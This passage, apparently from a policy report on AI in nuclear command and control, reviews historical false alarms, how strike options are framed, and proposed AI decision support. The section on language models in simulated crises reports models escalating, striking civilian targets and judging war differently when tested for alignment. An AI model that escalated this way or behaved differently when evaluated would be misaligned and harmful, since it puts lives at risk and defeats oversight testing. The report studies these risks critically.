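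Public sources do not show whether today's conferences use AI summaries or how often they occur. The 2011 instruction refers to "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences instead of the three older names, and Hayes cautions that the Pentagon may have replaced the instruction since. He found no current public equivalent of the 1979 and 1980 figures, although a quiet shift at the main satellite warning base may involve 6 to 20 missiles, and a day of war may involve hundreds. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* reports that the results of NC3 tests remain classified and that the testing rules it examined contain no measures of AI reliability. Outsiders cannot tell whether a medium assessment still moves a conference up automatically, which would determine how much depends on the software that drafts the assessment.

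## Where past false alarms were stopped

Every publicly known warning of a nuclear attack has turned out to be false. People recognized each false alarm before anyone fired a missile, usually during attack assessment or on the first conference calls. A new automated system could give officers more of the evidence they relied on to do this, or take it away.

The table lists ten cases. The last, in Hawaii, was a failure of public alerting and never entered the launch chain.

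| Incident | Where the error entered | Stage that caught it | What exposed it | Protective action | How high the news went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, Greenland, October 1960 | Radar received echoes from the moon | Attack assessment | Staff traced the echoes to the moon | None known | NORAD |
| Moorestown, New Jersey, October 28, 1962 | Test tape ran as a satellite came into view | Attack assessment | Nothing exploded at the predicted time | None known | NORAD |
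| Mount Hebo, Oregon, October 3, 1979 | Radar misread a falling rocket body | Threat Assessment Conference | No second radar confirmed it, and the impact time was passing | None known | White House military assistant |
| NORAD, November 9, 1979 | Simulated attack appeared on live displays | Threat Assessment Conference | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Fighters and the president's command plane took off | Possibly the national security adviser |
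| Kuril Islands, March 15, 1980 | Predicted landing area was too wide | Threat Assessment Conference | Further tracking put the impacts in Kamchatka | Bomber command raised readiness; command plane began to roll | White House military assistant |
| NORAD, June 3, 1980 | Chip in communications equipment failed | Missile Display Conference | Sensors showed nothing; displays disagreed | Bomber engines started; a Pacific command plane took off | White House military assistant, possibly the national security adviser |
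| NORAD, June 6, 1980 | Same chip | Missile Display Conference | Same evidence | Bomber engines started | Below a Threat Assessment Conference |
| Near Moscow, September 26, 1983 | Satellite detected sunlight on clouds | Satellite warning center | Only five missiles appeared | None known | Probably the General Staff |
| Northern Russia, January 25, 1995 | Notice of a research launch never reached the radar crew | Disputed | The rocket was heading away from Russia | Higher alert, by some accounts | Disputed, possibly President Yeltsin |
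| Hawaii, January 13, 2018 | State employee sent a public alert by mistake | Outside the chain | Military sensors had detected no missile | Residents took shelter | The whole state |

In most of these cases a sensor had detected something real, such as the moon, a rocket body or sunlight, and software or people misread it. Checking the warning against a second type of sensor, known as dual phenomenology, helps catch such errors. But in November 1979 and June 1980 the sensors were working and had detected nothing. The false missiles came from computers and communications equipment further along the warning system. A second sensor helps in such cases only if officers can still see the sensors' data.

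The National Security Archive notes that false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis, some of them involving NORAD, stayed virtually unknown for many years. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes one at Moorestown, where a test tape and a passing satellite confused radar operators, who reported that a missile from Cuba was about to land near Tampa, Florida. US bombers were then at DEFCON 2. Officers were sure the warning was false only after the predicted time of impact had passed.

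### November 9, 1979

The November 1979 alarm began when a software simulation of a large Soviet attack, used to test NORAD's computers, somehow reached the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) repeats this, but the National Security Archive calls the story a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could replicate the exact failure. In March 1980 he still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

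The same attack appeared on displays at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, so comparing them would not have exposed this alarm as false. The attack pattern also looked realistic, because programmers had designed it to resemble a Soviet attack. Wright points out that it had all the signs of an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and silos.

Data directly from the sensors showed that a NORAD missile warning was false, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained in a memo to President Carter that Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded to Brzezinski. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the infrared satellites had detected no launches. Officials at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong, and NORAD's staff noticed after about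 a minute. A Threat Assessment Conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after it began.

By then NORAD had sent up ten fighters. The president's airborne command post had also taken off, without the president or the defense secretary aboard. Accounts conflict on what the nuclear forces did. Wright says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019) writes of a "full alert". Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been involved and that no nuclear forces had increased their readiness. The State Department's *Soviets and the False Missile Alert* (1979), a cable for briefing NATO allies, gave the same account. Brown was probably the better witness, since he was writing to the president in a top-secret memo, although he also used the memo to suggest reassuring points for the press.

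Brown wrote that new rules on connecting test computers had made a repeat impossible. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but officials had refused for lack of funds.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that, according to reports, nobody had told the president or the defense secretary. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign to influence a coming NATO decision on missiles in Europe. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, disagreed in a memo that the National Security Archive has published. He asked whether Americans wouldn't be concerned if a Soviet false alarm had scrambled a dozen planes, and added that such alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed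 him.

### The telephone call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms may be about a different night. Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later became defense secretary, told it in a 1996 memoir. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that 250 Soviet missiles were coming. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and Odom called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing.

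The National Security Archive's 2012 account dated the call to November 9, 1979, but Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980. June fits better in some ways, because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and the false displays showed 200 missiles and later 2,020. But the National Security Archive has also quoted Odom telling Brzezinski about the June conference, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie", which he would hardly have needed to say if he had woken Brzezinski three times that night.

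Gates was repeating Brzezinski's account, and either man may have merged two alarms or embellished the story. This doubt matters because the call is the main evidence that a false warning nearly reached a US president. Whichever date is correct, Carter learned of the alarm only after it was over.

### A string of twos, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent a filler message to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. A failing 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

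The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, describes odd false readings on two days. On May 28, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while the display at the backup Pentagon center showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation. On June 3, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds, then 2,020 land-based missiles six minutes into the alarm. The Pentagon's display later showed 200 missiles, and soon afterward 220 that had supposedly landed.

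NORAD's display got its data by another route and never showed the false missiles. At the other posts, the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's numbers, so duty officers could see that no satellite or radar had detected a launch. Brown wrote that the officers knew from the start that the warning was probably false. Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater the same, and also cited the illogical sequence and the differences between displays.

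Even so, the conference and the bomber alert did not end until more than half an hour after the first false display.

The chip failed again three days later. Engineers had put the computers back into their June 3 configuration to reproduce the fault and had installed software to intercept it, but the software did not catch it. This time Strategic Air Command received a false warning of 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon one of six, and the backup center one of 2,020. Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines again, although everyone involved had just spent three days on an identical false alarm. The duty officer's standing orders left little room for judgment.

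According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper from July 1980, NORAD took three and a half minutes from the first display to formally report that there was no threat, and the conference ended seconds later. The bomber alert continued for another 13 minutes. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo sent that day, noted that officers had kept the incident from escalating to a Threat Assessment Conference and that the president's command plane had not moved.

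The chip probably does not explain everything, since a fault that only writes twos does not obviously produce 9,000 missiles, or six. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect circuit to fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Brown had found the way the system worked reassuring after the simulated attack in November, but in June he wrote that the new incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious".

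### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a center near Moscow that checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new Oko satellites. An alarm reported a missile launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, followed by four more. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), Petrov had about ten minutes to decide whether the attack was real. He judged that it was a false alarm.

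Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite had probably detected sunlight reflected off high clouds. Soviet designers had placed the satellites to view the American missile fields at a shallow angle, through a thick layer of atmosphere that would absorb background sunlight. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the clouds over Montana and the satellite lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. Each new patch of cloud that caught the light looked like another launch. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same fields from a second angle.

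Petrov gave two reasons for the decision. His briefings had always described an American attack as massive, and he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. Ground radars also showed nothing. But the Soviet radars could give only about 15 minutes of warning of missiles that took about 30 to arrive, so they would probably have shown nothing that early even in a real attack. The number of missiles was better evidence, but only because a small first strike seemed absurd.

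Petrov also knew the system well. His regular job was deputy head of the department that wrote its algorithms, and he spent most of his time improving its software, which had gone into service before it was ready. An ordinary duty officer might have trusted the computer more.

How much depended on Petrov is in dispute. Russia Matters reports that the alarms went automatically to the General Staff. Forden and colleagues consider this possible, because Petrov later recalled staff officers calling him for information. Several more command centers stood between him and any decision to launch. Podvig, who has studied Russian nuclear forces for decades, says the standard Soviet and Russian procedure is to wait for actual nuclear detonations. If so, a wrong judgment by Petrov would probably have raised the forces' readiness but not caused a launch. Higher readiness could still have been dangerous,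 coming weeks after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner and shortly before Able Archer, but it falls far short of the popular story that he saved the world. Petrov himself said foreigners exaggerated his heroism.

Investigators later criticized Petrov for not recording events as they happened. Petrov believed they wanted to blame human error rather than admit the hardware was flawed. Officers who heard about it would have learned that overruling the computer could damage a career even when the computer was wrong.

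### A research rocket, January 1995

On January 25, 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. It was large and fast, and its path resembled that of a Trident missile from a US submarine. Norway had notified more than 30 countries, including Russia, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crew. According to one Russian account, the notice gave the launch site but not the launch time, which depended on the weather.

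The small number of missiles had reassured Petrov, but Russian officers in 1995 had reason to take even one seriously. They were studying the possibility that an American attack would begin with a single nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to blind their radars. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, toward Spitsbergen.

Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) presents conflicting accounts of the incident. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA officer, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and had followed the rocket's path with his defense minister and generals. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the warning system activated automatically up to the briefcase, but that the alert reportedly never reached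 the missile crews.

Podvig thinks the alarm probably stopped at the command center of the early-warning army. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day and rates the danger at 3 out of 10. Yeltsin had a motive for publicity. The newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that he wanted to remind the West of Russia's power while the war in Chechnya was making its army look weak. The warning forces also had a motive, because they were resisting a transfer to another service.

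Sokov's account is perhaps the easiest to reconcile with the others, because an automatic alarm could have opened the briefcase without anyone seriously considering a launch. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, by contrast, says that strategic forces were on high alert and that Yeltsin, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff had their briefcases in hand. No public document shows how much Yeltsin was told, or when.

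The 2018 Hawaii alert also caused confusion, but among the public and on military bases. A state employee sent a message to phones across the islands warning of an incoming ballistic missile, and officials took 38 minutes to send a correction. Emails in Unredacted's *Federal Response to Hawaii Missile False Alert* show that senior officers were frustrated and questioned how the military communicated with the state. A Pacific Command employee wrote that most of his yoga class left after a woman shouted about a missile attack and ran out, but that most people around town went on getting their coffee.

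### Which clues would survive if one system combined everything

In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the most useful clue was sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. Officers would lose that clue if an AI system gave them only its conclusion. The 1980 display boards showed such data beside the computer's numbers, and a new display could do the same if the data reached it by a separate route.

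Disagreement between displays is an easier safeguard to lose, and engineers removed it in 1980 while fixing the chip problem. Brown told Carter that NORAD had switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and that all the command centers would now receive the same information. The switch was a sensible way to avoid the bad chip, but if the backup computer had made a mistake, every center would have seen the same one, as in November 1979.

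Software could easily recognize some implausible patterns. A simple rule could have rejected an alarm in which 220 missiles had landed without any explosions. But an AI system's mistakes would probably look more convincing than a random string of twos, particularly if developers had trained it on simulated attacks. The closest precedent is the November 1979 alarm, which showed a coherent false attack because the data came from a simulation.

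Whatever the warning system, a false alarm becomes evident when no missile arrives, but that would be too late to help an officer who had already recommended launching. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that when the Mount Hebo radar reported a missile, Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

A combined system would also have helped in some cases. In 1995, software that read incoming diplomatic notices could have matched the rocket to Norway's announcement. In March 1980, better tracking might have narrowed the predicted landing area before anyone opened a conference. Odom thought the duty officers might have avoided that conference, although he judged it prudent from what he heard on the line. Software can calculate when the moon will rise in front of a radar or when sunlight will reflect into a satellite's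 sensor.

After November 1979 the Pentagon restricted test computers, and after 1983 engineers rewrote the Soviet software to filter out reflections. These fixes were easy to specify because the mistakes had already happened. The Pentagon's restriction did not prevent the chip failures of 1980. Petrov could doubt the software without anyone having foreseen the fault, so a crew's knowledge of a system's weaknesses is worth keeping even when the system rarely fails.

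### Did the people work, or were they lucky?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. The electronics had produced false information, but "the human part correctly evaluated it" and prevented any irrevocable step. They stressed that trained people judged the data at every stage and that only those people could order action. Brown had reached much the same conclusion after the simulated attack.

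Sagan disagreed, according to the National Security Archive's summary. He argued that the alarms could have gone much worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or if political tension had been higher. Officers might then have launched bombers or gone further. Wright adds that the links to the radar sites could also have been down.

According to the senators' report, US sensors detected a possible threat to North America 69 times in the first half of 1980. If those detections were spread evenly, the chance that one would begin during a given half-hour alarm was about 1 in 130. That is low for one alarm, but NORAD estimated that its equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. The chance might also be higher in a crisis, when both sides could be moving and testing more missiles than usual.

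The argument about political tension has mixed support. Wright says that fairly calm U.S.-Soviet relations in November 1979 helped officers doubt the warning. But the June 1980 alarms came after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when relations were much worse, and officers still dismissed the data within minutes. They had strong evidence that the data were false, and nobody knows what they would have done with weaker evidence amid the same tension.

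Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the June data were false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real warning. An adversary could try to cause this by planting false warnings before an attack.

Sagan also complained that officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless technician for faults in how they had designed and run the system. The record partly supports this. Officials had refused to pay for a separate test computer, and the designers had made a routine line check look like an attack message. The Pentagon corrected both after the alarms, but it was less open to outside scrutiny. In June 1980, Odom, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, urged Brzezinski to set up a commission because the Joint Chiefs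 and Strategic Air Command "cannot be left to review the problems alone". A month later, according to a memo published by the National Security Archive, Odom opposed a study of accidental nuclear war, fearing it would turn the system into an "analysts' amusement park".

### The cases nobody can count

The publicly known false alarms are a small and unrepresentative sample. NORAD did not record false messages from its own computers before June 1980, so nobody knows how many there were. Odom wrote in a June 1978 note that there had already been three Threat Assessment Conferences that year, and little is known about two of them. The public did not learn of the May 1980 display until 2012. Petrov's alarm stayed secret until the early 1990s, when Yuri Votintsev, the retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile defense forces, disclosed it. Blair wrote that US warning failures continued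 after 1980 without triggering alerts. Almost nothing is public about false alarms in China, India or Pakistan.

Some of the missing cases would make the system look better, because officers probably dismissed many of them in seconds and nobody thought them worth recording. Others may be missing because a government found them embarrassing or frightening enough to keep secret.

The known cases also provide little evidence of how often people would misjudge a false alarm. Leaving out Hawaii, the table has nine alarms, all of which ended without a launch. If they were a fair sample, the chance of disaster in each could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. They are not a fair sample, because a false alarm that had started a nuclear war would have left few people to study it. Survivors would therefore see a list of alarms that ended well whether the period had been very dangerous or fairly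 safe.

Every warning on the list was also false, so an officer who dismissed all of them without looking at any evidence would have been right every time. That officer would have dismissed a real attack with the same confidence.

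## Options: how choices are framed for the leader

When officers cannot dismiss a warning, the discussion turns from whether an attack is real to what the president should do about it. Planners have already prepared the strike options, but the officers on the call still decide how to describe them and what to say about the risks of waiting.

### From emergency call to decision conference

Officials may begin to discuss responses on the emergency call where the president learns of a warning, but the president selects a strike and gives the order on a separate call, the nuclear decision conference. The deputy director of operations on duty at the Pentagon command center starts and runs this conference. According to Knight-Boyle, it begins once the discussion could soon lead to a launch order.

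In an emergency, the defense secretary or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs might be unreachable, and the president could be in the bunker under the White House, on an aircraft or in a moving car. The president might therefore have to rely mostly on a spoken summary from one officer, probably the head of Strategic Command.

A military aide, typically a major or a Navy officer of the same rank, carries the "football", a 40-pound briefcase, wherever the president goes. It holds the "black book" of prepared strikes. The book was a thick set of war plans until President Carter complained that nobody could use it quickly, and officials cut it down to a simpler set of attack options. A former aide to President Clinton compared the result to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The president can also choose to do nothing and wait for the warheads to land, but someone on the call may have to bring this up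 because it is not an attack option.

### Who writes the menu

The prepared strikes are based on guidance that each new president issues or inherits. Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, summarized such guidance as the president saying, "If deterrence fails, I want you to do the following things." The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn it into more specific instructions. Planners then pick targets and match them with weapons based on their explosive power, range and accuracy, while lawyers check that each option complies with the law of armed conflict.

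Strategic Command keeps revising the plans. If Russia dismantled some missile silos under an arms control agreement, planners would remove them from the strike, and if it built new ones, planners might add them. The objectives change less often, so a president who has not issued new guidance would be choosing among strikes designed to serve a predecessor's goals.

If none of the prepared strikes fits, the president can ask for a new one, a process known as adaptive planning. Planners can put together a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but they could not build one with hundreds of weapons and entirely new objectives during a crisis. One reason is that lawyers and planning teams at Strategic Command, the defense secretary's office and the Joint Staff still review every new plan, though faster than usual. Strategic Command has tried for decades to shorten the process. As its commander,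 Kehler had the staff practice on scenarios that the guidance did not cover. Looking back on the attacks of September 11, 2001, he blamed a failure of imagination and "a comfort in planning for things that we thought were going to happen".

Adaptive planning is therefore most useful in a regional war, when a president may have days to consider a limited strike. With missiles on the way and at most 13 minutes left, the president can realistically only choose from the menu of prepared options or wait. Because time is limited, any new option would also almost certainly be small, and offering a smaller strike can make people more willing to use nuclear weapons.

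### How the list changes the choice

Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, measured that effect in a survey of 2,957 American adults. Participants read a mock news article about a ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. They could continue the war and accept a stated number of American deaths, or end it with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. Half were told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and half were told 2 million. Later, everyone learned that the military had revised its plan, and chose again with both strikes among the options.

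| First choice offered | Chose a nuclear strike at first | Chose a nuclear strike once both were listed |
|---|---|---|
| Ground war, or a strike killing 100,000 | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| Ground war, or a strike killing 2 million | 27.6% | 40.0% |

Adding the smaller strike made nuclear use much more popular. Of the people who had preferred the ground war to killing 2 million, 169 switched to killing 100,000, and one called it "kind of like a bargain". Adding the larger strike hardly changed total support for nuclear use. Slovic and colleagues had expected it to work as a decoy, the way an overpriced item in a shop makes the one beside it look reasonable. Instead, some people moved to the larger strike and others went back to the ground war.

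The last column also shows that order matters. Both groups ended up with the same three choices, yet support for a strike was almost eight points higher among those who had started with the larger strike. Some of that gap may be due to people wanting to stay close to their first answer. A president who hears the largest strike first could be similarly affected, since every later option would sound moderate.

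Support for a nuclear strike also depended on how the article described American losses. When it did not mention American deaths, 13.8% chose the strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. When it gave 40,000 expected American deaths, 50% did. More than a fifth chose a nuclear strike to save only 100 soldiers. But across the whole survey, raising the number of Iranian dead twentyfold lowered initial support by just four points. Slovic and colleagues attribute this small drop to psychic numbing, the tendency for people's emotional response to stop growing in proportion to the number of deaths when that number is very large.

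A briefer has the same latitude in describing the consequences of waiting. The briefer could tell the president, with equal accuracy, that the country is about to lose some 400 missiles in their silos or that the submarines at sea will survive and can retaliate next week. If the survey is a guide, the first statement would push a president toward launching, especially if nobody mentioned the second.

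These were members of the public answering online at their own pace, and the strikes they considered differ from real options. Lawyers would be unlikely to approve a plan described as killing a given number of civilians. A real briefing would probably name military targets and give the deaths as a consequence, which might make them easier to overlook. Daniel Post, one of Slovic's co-authors and a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command, thinks presidents are open to the same influences. In Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, he warned that officials could raise the chance of nuclear use "just by listing different options".

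Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, tested whether it matters if the list of options includes not launching. In a survey experiment, more people declined to launch when the list included that option than when it contained only strikes with different death tolls. Many of those who chose not to launch would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concluded that such people wanted to refuse but, when not offered the option, lacked the presence of mind to ask for it. Another explanation is that people filling in a survey assume they must pick one of the answers, whereas a president can say no.

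Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente propose a simple remedy in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*: print "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strikes and in the same format, along with non-nuclear responses. This list would steer the president, as every list does. But a president already has the power to wait, so a page that leaves out that option describes the choice incorrectly.

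### Playing the president in virtual reality

Weiner and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, built a more realistic test called *The Nuclear Biscuit*, after the nickname for the card a president uses to prove identity. Participants wear a virtual-reality headset and take the oath as president. An alarm sounds, and an officer leads them to a secure room. In *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*, D'Agostino (2022) describes a clock there counting down from 15 minutes while a voice from Strategic Command presses for a decision before time runs out. The deadline is when incoming warheads would destroy the American silo missiles.

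The participant in the simulation has a sheet listing three possible strikes, with estimated deaths ranging from 5 to 45 million. Advisers also ask what should happen if the president dies. The simulation stops when the military aide shows the codes needed to order a launch, so nobody sees the result of the decision.

Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations between September and December 2021. The participants were Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton SGS, the university program that hosted the project. Its project page does not give the number of participants. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt 2025) contains transcripts of what participants did in the simulation and of interviews afterward.

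Riles's *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, citing a 2026 interview with Weiner, reports that two-thirds of the participants chose to launch, even when advisers had warned them that the information was uncertain or that the alarm might be false. In *’15 minutes to save the world’*, an earlier newspaper report reprinted by ISPR, Kütt said that the great majority so far had chosen one of the three strikes and that "only very few decided not to respond". The accounts don't quite match, since a third of the participants is more than very few. But Kütt was giving an interim count, and some participants may have neither launched nor refused, for instance because they ran out of time.

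Weiner told Riles that people under pressure fell back on language they had learned and tried to protect military assets more than human lives. The simulation probably encouraged this, because it counted down to the loss of missiles and listed three strike options on paper, so participants who wanted to wait had to think of that themselves. The design is reasonable for studying how real briefings work, if real briefings look like this, but it makes the two-thirds figure a poor estimate of what a president would do after a briefing that gave waiting equal space.

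Unlike presidents, the participants also had no staff they knew, no intelligence from the preceding weeks and no real lives at stake. Weiner and Kütt developed the simulation with Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, and its aim of showing how bad the system is might have influenced the script. Still, the simulation is one of very few studies in which people made this decision under a time limit.

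### What AI would do in the briefing

Saltini and colleagues describe three proposed uses of AI at this stage. Software would combine sensor data, intelligence reports and messages into a single account of the situation, and compare courses of action by simulating their possible outcomes. It would also keep target lists current, changing priorities as new intelligence arrived, so that an adaptive plan could start from fresh data. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to be used mainly in warning and decision support, with targeting secondary.

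General Anthony Cotton, who led Strategic Command at the time, told Congress in 2025 that AI would be central to modernizing the nuclear command network, including "enhanced decision support", and that humans would still make the final decisions. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI has begun. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic work with US nuclear weapons laboratories or the agency that oversees them. This evidence is weak because the work they describe is research and testing of what the models can do in the nuclear domain, which is very different from briefing a president.

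Military planning outside the nuclear field has gone further. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, distinguishes systems that help commanders see a battlefield from systems that suggest what to do. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril won in March 2025, is the second kind. It uses language models to draft operations plans and orders and to play out courses of action in automated wargames. The Pentagon planned to start with its Pacific and European commands and then extend the system to all combatant commands, which include Strategic Command. Drinkall describes no nuclear role for it.

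The strongest argument for using software here is that it could correct the flaws in a human briefing. However frightened the briefer was, software could list waiting as an option every time, show which forces would survive, and give the expected deaths on both sides in the same units. It could also let planners assemble a larger new strike than they can now.

If software planned a complex strike in two minutes, the legal review would become the slowest step, and officials would be under pressure to shorten it. A system that produced limited strike options on demand would also give a president more small options to compare with large ones, the change that raised support for nuclear use in Slovic's survey. Having the system rank the options would be the kind of decision automation that misled people most in the battlefield experiments when the machine was wrong.

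### Language models in simulated crises

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reviews an early wargame study in which five language models acted for countries over a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 set actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a war. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained further with human feedback on its answers. This suggests that training affects how warlike a model's choices are, so results from a public model may not apply to one that a military has retrained.

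*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used much more capable models and focused on nuclear crises. The models chose moves on a ladder where tactical nuclear use began at 450 and the top step, 1,000, was all-out nuclear war. All of them made nuclear threats. Anthropic's Claude used tactical weapons in 86% of its games and threatened a strategic attack in 64%, but never started an all-out nuclear war. In open-ended scenarios, one model used tactical weapons in only 17% of games. No losing model offered even a symbolic concession.

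All-out war was rare, and some of it was accidental, because the simulation could randomly escalate a move beyond what the model chose. In two games, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose 725 and 950, and chance raised both to 1,000, the level of all-out war. Choosing 950 is still an enormous risk, but it is different from choosing to destroy the other side.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) comes closer to the options stage than games in which models act as leaders, because its model is an adviser that makes a single recommendation. Two invented countries compete for a resource called "oranium", and only the model's side has nuclear weapons. After nine scripted rounds of rising pressure, the model picks the tenth move on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (nuclear launch). Only the language of the prompt varies, and the paper's full title includes the advice to ask in Japanese.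 If the language of a question can change the advice, two allied headquarters could get different recommendations from the same evidence. However, the scenario makes launching unusually attractive, since it ends the game and nobody can retaliate.

Drinkall tested whether models stay within the legal limits that human planners must observe. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose targets from a fixed list in 90 simulated crises across three regions. All three attacked civilian objects, which the law of armed conflict forbids, at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The civilian harm the models accepted also rose as the crises went on. Newer models have replaced all three, so the rates are out of date. The difference between models is more lasting evidence that choosing a supplier also means choosing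 how much civilian harm the draft plans will allow, and lawyers reviewing an adaptive plan would need to know that.

A model may also behave differently when it is being evaluated. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports this effect in its title. A military that tested its AI adviser only in obvious exercises might learn little about what the adviser would recommend in a real crisis. Its advice then could be more or less cautious than it was in testing.

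The simulations show that a fluent recommendation can depend on the choice of model, its training and even the wording of the request. They are much weaker evidence about command systems. Drinkall says the results do not predict how proprietary systems adapted for military use would behave. A real system might summarize prepared strikes without proposing any, and officers would stand between it and the president. Most of the simulations also leave out the leader who receives the advice. Tao's experiment included a person in that role but used scripted advice. In it, an apparently reliable AI more than tripled the share of people who launched.

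The forum essay *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* proposes using AI only as a check on human escalation. The system could recommend restraint or veto a step, but could never start or escalate an attack. The models in *AI Arms and Influence* refused to make concessions, which is a reason to doubt that existing models would do this well. A veto would also conflict with the president's sole authority. A system that could only argue for delay would avoid that conflict, and its mistakes would be less serious than those of an adviser that can recommend a strike. If it wrongly urged waiting during a real attack, the country could lose its silo missiles but would still have its submarines.

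## The order: what the leader's authorization adds

After the briefing, the president decides. Under the US rule of sole authority, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, even if every adviser on the call objects. Knight-Boyle traces the rule mainly to policy and custom, with legal support from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief.

The rule followed a case in which the leader's authorization added very little. In April 1945, Harry Truman had been president for less than two weeks when he read a memo by General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project. Groves assumed that the United States would use the bomb, and use it on Japan. In July he drafted a directive ordering the bomber force to attack one of four cities as soon as the weather allowed after about August 3, and to drop more bombs as they became ready. The secretary of war and the Army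 chief of staff approved it. The documents strongly suggest that Truman took no part in issuing it, though he could have stopped the attack and chose not to.

In August 1945 Truman ordered the atomic bombings to stop and took control of any further use of the weapons. In 1948 the National Security Council put the practice in writing, leaving the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required". Sole authority seems to have begun as a way for a president to restrain the military. More people now worry about the lack of any check on the president. In a poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, 61% of Americans said that sole authority made them uncomfortable.

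### What authentication proves

To give the order, the president must first prove their identity to the Pentagon command center with a code on a plastic card called the "biscuit". A machine at the National Security Agency reportedly generates a new code each day. This code cannot launch anything, though people often call it "the nuclear codes". The codes that unlock the missiles are in the Emergency Action Message that the command center sends to the crews.

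The president's card and the codes in the crews' safes keep impostors from ordering a launch, but they don't test the president's judgment. A president acting on a false alarm would read out the same code as one facing a real attack. The card and codes also don't show whether the president is sober or the order is lawful.

Even the identity check has had lapses. After a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his authentication card, and the FBI later found it in a trash can. President Clinton reportedly lost his card for months. A lost card would probably delay a genuine order rather than let a stranger start a war, since the stranger would also have to reach the command center and pass for the president.

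### When the military brings the warning

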